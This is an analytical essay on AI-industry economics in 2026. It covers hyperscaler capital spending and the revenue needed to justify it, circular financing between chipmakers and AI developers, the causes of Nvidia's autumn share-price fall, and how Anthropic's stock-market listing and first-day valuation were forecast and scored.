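Shipping shows how heavy investment can go wrong. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2015) studied companies that carry bulk cargo such as coal and grain. When freight rates were high, owners paid high prices for ships and ordered many new ones, but then earned poor returns. Greenwood and Hanson argue that owners expected high rates to last longer than they did and paid too little attention to competitors' orders.

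Suppose there is work for ten more ships than exist. Five owners each correctly see the shortage and order ten ships, without accounting for the others' orders. When the 50 ships arrive, 40 of them have nothing to carry, and shipping rates collapse for everyone.

S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reported in March that customers want more computing power than the hyperscalers can supply, and Morgan Stanley said the same in August. Defenders of AI spending often cite this shortage, which is good evidence that the equipment already in place is being used. But shipowners also ordered most heavily when ships were scarce, so a shortage today is a poor guide to returns once everyone's orders have arrived. AI servers wear out much sooner than ships, however, so a surplus should disappear faster.

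Money may also run short. Epoch AI extended the trends in five hyperscalers' capex and operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in, and projected that capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. This was roughly right, as capex exceeded operating cash flow that quarter by about $25 billion at the four largest companies combined, according to figures in 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026), and only Microsoft's cash flow still covered its spending. Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. It expected capex to overtake cash flow at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of that year, but both happened in 2026.

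Companies that spend more than they earn must draw down savings, borrow or sell shares. According to S&P Global (2026), investment booms turn when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. That cost depends on what investors require, so a long-range capex forecast now has some of the same uncertainty as a share-price forecast.

Investors have already reacted badly to some of the spending. Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised its 2026 spending guidance to as much as $205 billion. By late August, the five hyperscalers' shares had returned an average of −3.6% since the start of the year, while those of five companies that depend heavily on their spending had returned 100%. Analysts chose those five companies recently, with the benefit of hindsight, which exaggerates the gap. Still, an investor who correctly forecast record capex and bought shares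 in the hyperscalers would have made no money.

### The revenue needed to justify the spending

The four companies' guidance for 2026 capex is about $730 billion. Goldman's economists treat hyperscaler capex above its 2022 level as AI investment. Subtracting Vanguard's figure of $159 billion for 2022 gives a rough estimate of about $570 billion in AI investment for 2026.

Alphabet says about 65% of its technical investment goes on servers and networking equipment that last six years, and 35% on data centres that last between seven and 40. Assume that the same split applies to all four companies, that the data centres last 20 years and that investors require a return of 10% a year. The yearly payment that recovers an investment and earns a return *r* over *n* years is:

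yearly capital cost = investment × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

The equipment costs $85 billion a year and the buildings $23 billion, or $108 billion in total. If 60% of revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs, the companies need about $180 billion of extra revenue a year for six years, before tax, to justify their 2026 spending alone.

| Assumptions | Revenue needed each year |
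|---|---|
| Servers last 6 years, 10% return, 60% margin | $180 billion |
| Required return of 15% | $215 billion |
| Servers last 4 years | $235 billion |
| Margin of 40% | $270 billion |
| All three changes together | $405 billion |

The margin and the servers' lifespan matter most, and nobody knows either with much confidence. This generation of chips has not yet been in use for six years.

Axios' *AI's problem* (2024) reports a simpler rule, proposed that year by David Cahn of the venture-capital firm Sequoia: companies need revenue of about four times what they spend on Nvidia data centres. He estimated that spending at $150 billion a year, which implies $600 billion in revenue. Critics have compared such figures with a single year's AI revenue, which is too harsh if the equipment lasts several years. Spread over six years, the required revenue would be $100 billion a year.

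Equipment bought in earlier years also has to earn back its cost. Goldman estimates that worldwide AI investment since 2022 will reach $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026. On the first row's assumptions, that requires more than $550 billion of revenue a year, whereas the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was about $130 billion in the autumn. The comparison leaves out revenue from AI products that hyperscalers sell themselves and from the extra advertising that AI brings Meta and Google. But it also makes the spending look easier to justify, because AI developers pass on only part of their revenue to the owners of data centres.

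If the two companies' revenue triples in each of the next two years, it will approach $1.2 trillion. But the investment Goldman expects in 2027 and 2028 would raise the revenue needed to about $1.6 trillion, though other AI revenue might cover the difference. The spending therefore makes sense only if AI revenue keeps growing at close to its recent pace for about two more years. This is a much stronger assumption than that AI is useful or that customers will pay for it.

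Some analysts have questioned whether the spending will pay off. Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, warned in 2024 that building things the world has no use for "typically ends badly". Analysts at Citi wrote in August 2025 that delivering AI often cost more than customers gained from it, and that this was hard to see because venture capital and corporate cash covered the losses. They still expected the investment to pay off, and forecast that AI sales would grow from $43 billion in 2025 to $780 billion by 2030.

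Defenders of the spending reply that the companies can afford to be wrong. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) compares capex of $127 billion in the second quarter of 2025 with total revenue of $720 billion. That argument is weaker now that capex exceeds operating cash flow at three of the four largest spenders. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made a better argument to Barron's in August 2026. She said that OpenAI and Anthropic are the hyperscalers' customers, and that their revenue shows people will pay for what the data centres produce.

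### Suppliers that finance their customers

Wachter's argument works only if AI developers pay for computing with money from their own customers. Critics say that much of that money comes from the developers' suppliers, which they call circular financing. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use Nvidia's chips.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of gross profit, and owns a stake in its customer. It has also paid out $3 billion more than it received. The chips can be used however they were financed, so a forecast of installed computing power is unaffected. But the $10 billion of revenue is not evidence that anyone outside the deal wants to buy AI services,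 and a forecaster who extrapolates from it is partly assuming that the chipmaker will keep funding its customers. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and its investment.

Long contracts raise a similar problem even when the supplier invests nothing. In September 2025 Oracle reported $455 billion of contracted future revenue, much of it from AI companies. This included OpenAI's promise to pay about $60 billion a year, about three times OpenAI's revenue run rate at the end of 2025. Axios' *What Wall Street needs to regain its AI confidence* points out that such contracts are not guaranteed, because customers can cancel or renegotiate them and the supplier may fail to deliver on time.

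Anthropic's accounts make the charge easier to test. Its revenue in the September quarter covered about 97% of its operating costs, so customers paid for nearly all of the computing it used. We can't assume the same of OpenAI, which has published no such accounts, or of the much larger bills both companies have agreed to pay in later years.

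## Nvidia in autumn 2026: record revenue and a falling share price

Much of the hyperscalers' capex goes on Nvidia's chips, so anyone who foresaw the growth in capex would also have expected Nvidia's revenue to grow quickly. Revenue did grow quickly, and analysts' forecast for the quarter ending in October 2026 was only about 6% too low. But Nvidia's valuation fell by almost half between 6 October and 20 November.

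### From the record to the latest close

The S&P 500 reached a record on 6 October. *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total value of the index's companies that day at about $70 trillion. Nvidia's shares peaked the same day, when the company was valued at about $5.7 trillion. By 15 October, AI shares were falling on fears that rising interest rates would hold back investment in AI, according to *Nasdaq slides to near one-month low as AI rout deepens* (CNA, 2026).

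The first very large fall came on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections. The S&P 500 lost 4.4% and Nvidia 9.3%. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the fall to voters' support for limits on data centres.

A week later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned after revelations about his private life raised questions about national security. The company reported record results on 17 November under an interim chief executive, and its shares fell 23% that week. On 23 November the board reinstated Huang, and the shares rose 33% in a day. They have since lost about two-thirds of that gain.

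| Date | Event | Nvidia's valuation | Below the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Record close | $5.7 trillion | – |
| 11 November | Last close before Huang resigned | $4.19 trillion | 26% |
| 12 November | Resignation | $4.01 trillion | 30% |
| 20 November | Three days after the results | $3.03 trillion | 47% |
| 23 November | Huang's return | about $4.0 trillion | 30% |
| 1 December | Huang answers questions in Congress | about $3.8 trillion | 34% |
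| 4 December | Nvidia delays its quarterly accounts | $3.35 trillion | 41% |

Some of these valuations are calculated from share prices. 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026) gave a price of $136.81 and a valuation of $3.30 trillion during trading on 4 December, which implies about 24.1 billion shares. The figure for 12 November uses the closing price of $166.19 in Mawson (2026), *NVIDIA is comeback kid as shares rocket*. The 34% for 1 December comes from Associated Press' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). The last row uses the closing fall of 7.81% in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

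The S&P 500 lost roughly $8 trillion between 6 October and 20 November. Nvidia made up about 8% of the index at the start and accounted for a third of the loss.

### Splitting the fall

Nvidia's latest reported quarterly revenue was $96.2 billion when its shares peaked, or $385 billion annualized. By 20 November it was $115.8 billion, or $463 billion annualized. Valuation is revenue times a multiple, so the log change in valuation is the sum of the log changes in revenue and in the multiple.

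| | 6 October | 20 November | Log change | 4 December | Log change since 6 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, at a yearly pace | $385 billion | $463 billion | +0.19 | $463 billion | +0.19 |
| Multiple | 14.8 | 6.5 | −0.82 | 7.2 | −0.72 |
| Valuation | $5.7 trillion | $3.03 trillion | −0.63 | $3.35 trillion | −0.53 |

The multiple fell by more than half. If an investor had known on 6 October exactly what revenue Nvidia would report, and had assumed that the multiple would stay the same, they would have forecast a valuation of $6.9 trillion. They would have been closer if they had assumed that the valuation wouldn't change.

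This split overstates revenue's contribution, because investors already expected some of the growth on 6 October. Nvidia's guidance was $108 billion for the quarter and is $130 billion for the following one, which includes an extra week. Scaled to the usual 13 weeks, the second figure is $121 billion. When guided revenue replaces past revenue in the calculation, revenue adds 0.11 and the multiple subtracts 0.74, so the multiple still accounts for more than the whole fall.

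Using profits instead of past revenue gives nearly the same result. Nvidia's adjusted profit per share rose from $2.22 to $2.68 between the two quarters, while its share price fell from about 27 times annualized profit per share to about 12 times.

A multiple this low is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's own forecast. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026), the company raised its forecast of revenue growth for its next financial year, which begins in early 2027, from about 70% to about 75%. The three quarters already reported plus guidance for the current quarter give revenue of about $424 billion this year, so 75% growth would bring next year's to about $740 billion. If Nvidia kept 52% of that as net profit, roughly the margin its latest guidance implies, it would earn $385 billion. Its market value on 20 November was 7.9 times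 that amount.

If Nvidia paid out all its profit and investors required a return of 10% a year, the constant-growth formula for share prices would imply that a price of 7.9 times next year's profit means profit will shrink by almost 3% a year forever after that. Investors may have expected such a decline, doubted that Nvidia would grow by 75%, or required a return much higher than 10%. The price alone can't show which. Economists face the same problem when they try to separate cash-flow news from discount-rate news.

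Lenders were much calmer than shareholders. The rating agency Moody's kept Nvidia's debt at Aa1, its second-highest grade, and only lowered the outlook from positive to stable. Nvidia could repay its debts even if profits fell a long way, but someone who bought the shares in October needed profits to keep growing for years.

### Why shares can fall after good results

Nvidia's results in August 2026 are the simplest example, because Huang was still firmly in charge. Revenue clearly beat analysts' expectations and the company gave a strong outlook, but the shares fell in after-hours trading, as *Und die Aktie fällt trotzdem* (2026) reported.

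Beating the consensus isn't much of a surprise when a company does it regularly. *Nvidia crushes earnings estimates* (Mark, 2026) gives a consensus revenue forecast of $109.1 billion for the October quarter, which Nvidia beat by 6%. If investors had learned from earlier quarters to expect revenue 5% above the published consensus, they would have expected $114.6 billion, and the surprise would have been only about 1%.

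The extra revenue also adds very little direct value. Nvidia's revenue was $6.7 billion higher than analysts expected. At its net profit margin of 56%, that is worth $3.8 billion to shareholders, or about 0.1% of the company's valuation. Even mild pessimism about later years can outweigh that.

Nvidia's outlook in November was less impressive than the headline figure suggests. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reproduces the details. Revenue of $130 billion would be 12% more than in the previous quarter, but the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so weekly revenue would rise by only 4%. Nvidia also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72%. Taking the middle of each range, operating profit works out as follows:

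October quarter: $77.5 billion / 13 = $5.96 billion a week

January quarter: ($130 billion × 0.715 − $11.0 billion) / 14 = $5.85 billion a week

If Nvidia only meets this guidance, weekly operating profit will fall by about 2%, but the company usually sets its guidance cautiously. If revenue beats the guidance by 7%, as it did in the October quarter, weekly operating profit will rise by about 6%.

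The guidance probably didn't cause the fall that followed. The market analyst Antonio Di Giacomo told Mawson that the outlook was better than investors had expected, and the shares rose slightly in the hours after it came out. More than half of that week's fall came on the Friday, when Reuters reported that the US stock-market regulator was looking into Nvidia's accounting. An investor who saw only the results and the week's share price could easily have concluded that the market disliked the results.

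### Revenue forecasts and price forecasts compared

Analysts have forecast Nvidia's next-quarter revenue quite accurately. For the October quarter of 2025, they expected $54.74 billion and Nvidia reported $57.01 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia*. A year later, their error was slightly larger.

| Forecast | Amount | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | | | |
| Analysts, October quarter of 2025 | $54.7 billion | $57.0 billion | +0.04 |
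| Analysts, October quarter of 2026 | $109.1 billion | $115.8 billion | +0.06 |
| Nvidia's guidance, October quarter of 2026 | $108 billion | $115.8 billion | +0.07 |
| Same yearly growth as in the previous quarter, October quarter of 2026 | $117.4 billion | $115.8 billion | −0.01 |
| Same growth as last year, year to January 2027 | $357 billion | about $424 billion, with guidance | +0.17 |
| **Valuation** | | | |
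| No change from 11 November to 4 December | $4.19 trillion | $3.35 trillion | −0.22 |
| No change from 6 October to 4 December | $5.7 trillion | $3.35 trillion | −0.53 |
| Conference audience, end of 2026 | $6 trillion | $3.35 trillion so far | −0.58 |

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Forecasts $130 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Revenue, Plus or Minus 3%* (2026) puts the middle of Nvidia's guidance for the October quarter of 2026 at $108 billion. The analysts' consensus was only 1% higher, so analysts seem to have stayed close to the guidance, as with hyperscaler capex. Assuming that revenue would again grow 106% from a year earlier, as it had in the previous quarter, would have given a more accurate forecast than either. The small errors are therefore good evidence that Nvidia's revenue is predictable one quarter ahead, but weak evidence of analysts' skill.

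Revenue was harder to forecast a full year ahead. Nvidia's revenue grew by 65% in the year to January 2026. A forecast of the same growth for the current year would give $357 billion, about 16% less than the likely total.

The price comparisons in the table depend heavily on their starting dates. The price on 6 October was the highest on record, though it could be identified as the peak only in hindsight, and 11 November was the last close before a scandal. On 5 November the shares were 2.6% below where they started the year, so a January forecast of "no change" would have been almost perfect then. It would have been far too low a month earlier and far too high two weeks later. A revenue forecast doesn't depend on the exact day, because revenue adds up over a whole quarter.

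Nvidia's share price changed little over the year because two large changes roughly cancelled out. Between January and 5 November, its latest quarterly revenue rose from $57.0 billion to $96.2 billion, so its price-to-revenue multiple must have fallen by about 42%. A forecaster who expected both to stay the same would have been right about the price despite being wrong about revenue and the multiple.

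Analysts' price targets, which are usually forecasts of a share's price in 12 months, have a poor record. Bradshaw, Brown and Huang (2013), in *Do sell-side analysts exhibit differential target price forecasting ability?*, studied targets for US shares issued between 2000 and 2009. The average absolute error was 45%. Share prices met 38% of the targets at the end of the 12 months and 64% at some point during them. Some analysts were consistently more accurate than others, but the differences were too small to be of much use.

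That 45% is for a year and the 6% error in revenue is for a quarter, so comparing them directly would be unfair. If price errors grow with the square root of time, 45% over a year corresponds to about 22% over a quarter, still roughly four times the analysts' error for Nvidia's revenue. The gap may be narrower at longer horizons, since De la O and Myers found only a moderate correlation between one-year profit forecasts and outcomes, though forecasts of returns did much worse.

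Many professional predictions about Nvidia's shares that autumn were too vague to score. On 20 November Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research told MarketWatch that he expected the shares to stabilise the following week. The fund manager David Miller said they were vulnerable to more selling but could rebound sharply. The shares rose 33% on the next trading day because of a decision that neither man had predicted. After the rebound, Nigel Green of the financial advisers deVere Group said that Nvidia's value could double, but he gave no date. By 4 December it had fallen another 16%.

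### Too many causes for a clean test

Huang's resignation and return had large effects on the share price, but they can't explain the whole fall, because about half of it (−0.31 out of −0.63 in logs) came before he resigned. The rest came in the seven trading days that began with his resignation.

The effect of his return on the share price is the easiest to separate from that of other news. It surprised investors, because Nvidia's chair had said six days earlier that there were no plans to bring him back, and the company published no new sales figures that day. His return added almost $1 trillion to Nvidia's valuation, about twice its annual revenue, which a revenue forecast could not have predicted. The gain nearly reversed the fall since his resignation.

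In the week that Nvidia fell 23%, the memory-chip maker Micron fell nearly 24% with no change in its own management, which makes it harder to blame Nvidia's fall on Huang's departure alone. Investors may mainly have been losing confidence in AI, but Nvidia's troubles may also have hurt Micron. Charu Chanana, an investment strategist at Saxo, told Mawson that Huang's departure had raised fears that Nvidia would become more cautious about financing the companies that buy its chips. If it did, demand could fall across the industry, and investors would have reason to lower their expectations of future cash.

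Interest rates also affect share prices, but they don't explain Nvidia's biggest daily moves. On 5 November the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 4.90% to 4.84%, and Nvidia's shares fell. On 1 December the yield rose from 4.93% to 5.05%, and the shares rose. On 4 December the yield fell from 5.08% to 5.02%, and the shares fell. If interest rates had been the main cause, the shares would have moved in the opposite direction on each of these days.

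Three days don't rule out a slower effect, especially because frightened investors often sell shares and buy government bonds on the same day, which lowers yields. But the change in yields was small. A permanent rise of a quarter of a percentage point in the discount rate would lower the price of a typical share by about 6%. Investors may also have demanded a larger reward for risk. The VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in the S&P 500, rose by more than 65% on 5 November.

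The elections don't explain the fall well either. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, rose 3% the day after the vote and fell 3.4% the day after that. If voters' views on data centres had caused the fall, it would probably have come on the first day. Export controls are another political risk. Nvidia's guidance already assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, but the company could still lose sales in other countries if some of the chips sold there were ending up in China.

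The accounting inquiry could also undermine the revenue side of the comparison. On 4 December Nvidia delayed its quarterly filing and reported weaknesses in its financial controls, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). Nvidia said investors could no longer rely on earlier statements by the company or its auditor that those controls worked. It is also re-examining some shipments in Taiwan and how it accounted for them.

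Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, interpreted the filing to mean that the weaknesses had not caused errors in the published accounts. Any errors the reviews do find would have to reduce Nvidia's October-quarter revenue by about 6% to bring it down to what analysts had expected, and by far more to justify the fall in its valuation. An inquiry can still lower the share price before it finds anything, because investors don't know how large a correction might be.

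Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on the day of the delay, but other AI shares fell at least as much. An hour before the market closed, the chipmakers Broadcom and Advanced Micro Devices were down 8.1% and 7.8%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, was down 12%, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, so investors were selling AI shares in particular.

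One likely reason was disappointing revenue at OpenAI. Xinhua reported that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. That puts the target at about $62 billion and the log error at −0.22. Epoch AI's growth trend for OpenAI matched the reported figure in September but gives about $61 billion for the end of November, which is too high by almost as much. The run rate is still above the $44 billion implied by OpenAI's original, less ambitious budget for 2026.

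Until then, nearly all forecasts of AI companies' revenue had been too low. Revenue first fell clearly short of a forecast when AI share prices were already falling. Nvidia's share price can fall as soon as investors doubt that its customers can keep buying. The same problem would take longer to affect its revenue, because customers commit to buying chips well before they pay for them.

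## Anthropic's stock-market listing, November 2026

Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 each on the evening of 18 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering (first sale of shares to the public) on record. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day, in a week when Nvidia's shares fell 23%. They opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 and fell another 8% on 20 November, to about $89.

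The offering raised $93.5 billion, including money from extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven of Anthropic's suppliers, including Google and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price.

### From private rounds to the offer price

The table shows Anthropic's valuation at three of its private funding rounds and at the listing, each divided by the latest run rate at the time. Anthropic announced the private valuations when it raised the money, and the May run rate comes from Fortune.

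| Date | Event | Valuation | Run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private round | $61.5 billion | about $1 billion (January) | 62 |
| September 2025 | Private round | $183 billion | $5 billion (August) | 37 |
| May 2026 | Private round | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| 18 November 2026 | Offer at $83 | $1.51 trillion | $81 billion (October) | 19 |
| 19 November 2026 | First close at $97.17 | $1.76 trillion | $81 billion (October) | 22 |

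Between May and the offer, the valuation rose by 56%, a log change of +0.44. Revenue contributed +0.54 and the falling multiple −0.10. A forecaster who knew in May what the October run rate would be, and assumed a constant multiple, would have expected a valuation of about $1.7 trillion, which is too high but much closer than a forecast of no change. Anthropic's revenue growth easily outweighed the fall in its multiple, whereas Nvidia's valuation that autumn depended mostly on its multiple.

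These valuations include the cash investors had just paid in, so they rise faster than the value of an existing share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026) counted 16.94 billion shares, which implies a June price of about $59 per share. The offer price was 41% higher, but the valuation was up 51% because Anthropic had sold about 1.3 billion new shares for $105 billion.

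### Thirteen or eighteen billion shares

News outlets reported different valuations for Anthropic at the end of its first day of trading. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story, gave roughly $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gave $1.3 trillion. At the closing price, the first figure corresponds to about 18 billion shares and the second to about 13 billion.

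Both counts come from the prospectus, the document that describes the offering to investors. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, worked through the final version:

| What counts as a share | Number | Value at $83 | Value at $97.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares outstanding under accounting rules | 12.4 billion | $1.03 trillion | $1.20 trillion |
| Shares legally outstanding | 13.2 billion | $1.10 trillion | $1.28 trillion |
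| Those plus all shares Anthropic may have to issue | 18.1 billion | $1.51 trillion | $1.76 trillion |

The first two counts differ by 847 million shares that Anthropic placed in a fund belonging to its own subsidiary. Most of the extra shares in the largest count would go to employees and Amazon.

Employees hold stock units, which turn into shares if the employee stays long enough, and options to buy shares at a fixed price. The share count includes only some of the shares under option, because employees pay for them. If employees use options to buy 100 shares at $20 each when the share price is $80, Anthropic receives $2,000, enough to buy back 25 shares, so the count rises by 75.

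Amazon lent Anthropic $6.2 billion through notes that convert into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 a share. Because a rule limits Amazon to 12% of the company, only 293 million of those shares could be issued at the listing. The other 1.55 billion are included only in the largest count of Anthropic's shares.

The largest share count gives an investor a better estimate of how much of Anthropic's future profit belongs to each share. Amazon has little reason to give up shares that cost it $3.37 each. The count is probably slightly too high, since some employees will leave before they earn all their shares.

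Using 18.1 billion shares instead of 13.2 billion raises the valuation by 0.32 in logs, twice the rise from the offer price to the first close. When Anthropic announced its price range on 10 November, headline valuations ranged from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026). On the first day, Google Finance showed a market value of $1.27 trillion but a count of 7.58 billion shares, which implies a value of only $730 billion. That count may cover only one class of shares.

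Even Amazon and Anthropic, which knew the Amazon notes best, valued them differently before the listing. Amazon's accounts implied $79.44 for each share it could claim, and Anthropic's implied $70.91.

### Forecasts of the first day

Scoring a forecast of Anthropic's valuation requires knowing which shares to count, and few forecasters specified this. The table therefore shows each forecast's score against both valuations at the first close, $1.28 trillion on the smaller share count and $1.76 trillion on the larger.

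| Date | Forecast | Log error, 13.2 billion shares | Log error, 18.1 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | FutureSearch, median of $1.10 trillion | +0.16 | +0.47 |
| July | Private trading, $1.2 trillion | +0.07 | +0.38 |
| October | Press expectations, $2 trillion | −0.44 | −0.13 |
| 4 November | Polymarket, $1.50–1.75 trillion | −0.24 | +0.08 |
| 18 November | MNX futures, $1.74 trillion | −0.30 | +0.01 |
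| 19 November, before trading | Polymarket, $1.25–1.50 trillion | −0.07 | +0.25 |

*Anthropic IPO Date, Price, and Valuation*, a guide from the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, gives FutureSearch's forecast. The July figure, from Dina (2026), *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*, was a price in private trading, which serves as a forecast that the valuation would not change. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, recalls the earlier expectation of $2 trillion. Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* tracked the price of futures sold by MNX, which are contracts whose value follows Anthropic's valuation.

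Three of the six errors change sign depending on the share count. The MNX price was almost exactly right on the larger count and 35% too high on the smaller one. It was probably based on the larger count, since on the smaller one it implied a share price of $132.

On the prediction market Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price is roughly the traders' estimate of the event's probability. On 4 November, traders in *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave a 65.5% chance to a valuation of $1.50–1.75 trillion at the first close and only 6.5% to $1.25–1.50 trillion. The lower range was correct because Polymarket counts only outstanding shares. The traders' forecast was worse than giving each of the market's eight possible outcomes an equal 12.5% chance.

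Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%*, reported that the probability of the correct range had risen to 62% by the morning of 19 November, from 8% a month earlier. Duprey explains the gap by the share count. If traders were using 18.1 billion shares in early November, the middle of their favourite range implied a price of about $90, slightly below the actual close, so they underestimated the share price but still overestimated the valuation. Alternatively, they may have understood the rule and expected a price of about $123, then lost confidence as AI shares fell. The odds alone can't show which explanation is right. Traders had also staked little money, with total trading of about $319,000 by 4 November.

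The banks' price range avoids the counting problem because it is a price per share. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still gave a range of $70–78 on 17 November, the day before the company settled on a price of $83. The first close was 31% above the middle of that range. The gap is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because banks set a range partly to attract buyers and often leave room for the price to rise on the first day.

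FutureSearch's forecast is arguably the best test, since it was made five months before the listing and gave a range of $750 billion to $1.7 trillion. The outcome was within that range on the smaller count and just above it on the larger. On either count, the error is smaller than the +0.81 by which Anthropic's more ambitious revenue plan fell short, although that plan was made more than twice as far in advance. Anthropic's revenue has not clearly been easier to forecast than its valuation.

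### Working backwards from the price

Instead of forecasting what Anthropic should be worth, an investor can start from the price and work out how large the company must become to justify it. Suppose investors value it at $1.75 trillion and require a return of 10% a year, and it pays no dividends and issues no further shares. In ten years it must be worth:

$1.75 trillion × 1.10¹⁰ = $4.5 trillion

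If investors then pay 25 times yearly profit, Anthropic must earn about $182 billion a year. If it keeps 25% of its revenue as profit, that requires:

$182 billion / 0.25 = about $730 billion of revenue

Starting from a run rate of $81 billion, revenue must grow by about 25% a year for ten years. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Revenue needed in ten years | Growth a year |
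|---|---|---|
| 25% margin, 25 times profit | $730 billion | 25% |
| 15% margin | $1.21 trillion | 31% |
| 15 times profit | $1.21 trillion | 31% |
| 15% margin and 15 times profit | $2.02 trillion | 38% |
| Required return of 12% | $870 billion | 27% |
| Starting valuation of $1.3 trillion | $540 billion | 21% |

The second and third rows match because value is revenue times margin times multiple, so cutting either the margin or the multiple by 40% has the same effect. The same formula can be used to estimate today's value from future revenue. If Anthropic reaches $730 billion of revenue but keeps only 15% of it, the company is worth $1.05 trillion today instead of $1.75 trillion, even though its present revenue is $81 billion a year in both cases.

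Anthropic's accounts don't settle whether 15% or 25% is the better guess, because the company made a small operating loss in the September quarter. Its net results help even less. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion over the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge. A rise in the share price can also cause losses, because Anthropic records the Amazon notes as a debt at their current value. If the price rises from $83 to $120 and stays there until the end of the quarter, the remaining notes become about $57 billion more valuable, and Anthropic must report the increase as a cost more than three times its revenue for the September quarter.

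Analysts who made similar calculations got very different answers. PitchBook (2026) estimated that justifying May's $965 billion valuation would require revenue of $345–450 billion by 2030 and a gross margin of 40–50%. At 25% growth a year, Anthropic's run rate would be about $200 billion by late 2030. PitchBook's revenue requirement is roughly twice that, for a much lower valuation. PitchBook also calculated that a gross margin below 35% would reduce the company's value by 70–81%.

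In October, Cape Fear Advisors estimated the returns for a buyer who paid $2 trillion for Anthropic. If revenue is about $82 billion next year and then grows at Alphabet's fastest ten-year pace, the buyer earns 2.2–4.5% a year, less than the 5% or so on US government bonds. If next year's revenue is $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4–13.9% a year. The lower case now looks too pessimistic, since repeating October's sales all year would bring in $81 billion. But the comparison shows that a one-year revenue forecast can matter a great deal to a long-term investor if later growth builds on it.

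Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, rejects the whole exercise of valuing Anthropic. He argues that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and suspects that nobody producing trillion-dollar valuations knows what the AI industry will look like in five years. This is a strong objection to any claim to know Anthropic's true value, but a weaker one to the backward calculation, which only sets out what a buyer at today's price has to believe.

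### The opening-day swing

Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion at the opening price of $111.50, according to the Associated Press, half a trillion dollars more than at the offer price the evening before. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), the shares then fell to about $97 within roughly 30 minutes, erasing about half of the gain.

The valuation applies the price of the shares being traded to all 18 billion shares, including billions that their owners were not allowed to sell. Nobody paid half a trillion dollars into the company or took a quarter of a trillion out. By 12:17 that afternoon, investors had traded 312 million shares, worth between $30 billion and $36 billion. That was at most 2.4% of the shares outstanding, since some may have been traded more than once.

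A small supply of shares can raise the price even if nobody changes their mind about the company. Suppose 1,000 investors each want one share, and the most they would pay is spread evenly between $50 and $150. If 80 shares are on sale, the price settles at about $142, because only the 80 investors willing to pay the most can buy one, compared with about $100 if 500 are on sale. Anthropic's offering, including the banks' option, came to 8% of the shares outstanding.

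The opening price is good evidence that some investors badly wanted more shares than they received in the offering, but poor evidence of what the whole company would sell for. The fall that followed is equally poor evidence of bad news about Anthropic, especially since the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.3% that day.

The price has kept swinging since. It fell to $73.85 in the week of 23 November, then closed at $106.45 on the 30th, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). In early December it closed at $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Someone who bought at the opening price was down 34% at the low and up 7% at the December close, less than two weeks later. Between those two points, the valuation rose by about $830 billion on the larger share count,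 or ten times the yearly revenue run rate, though Anthropic had no earnings report due before the end of the year.

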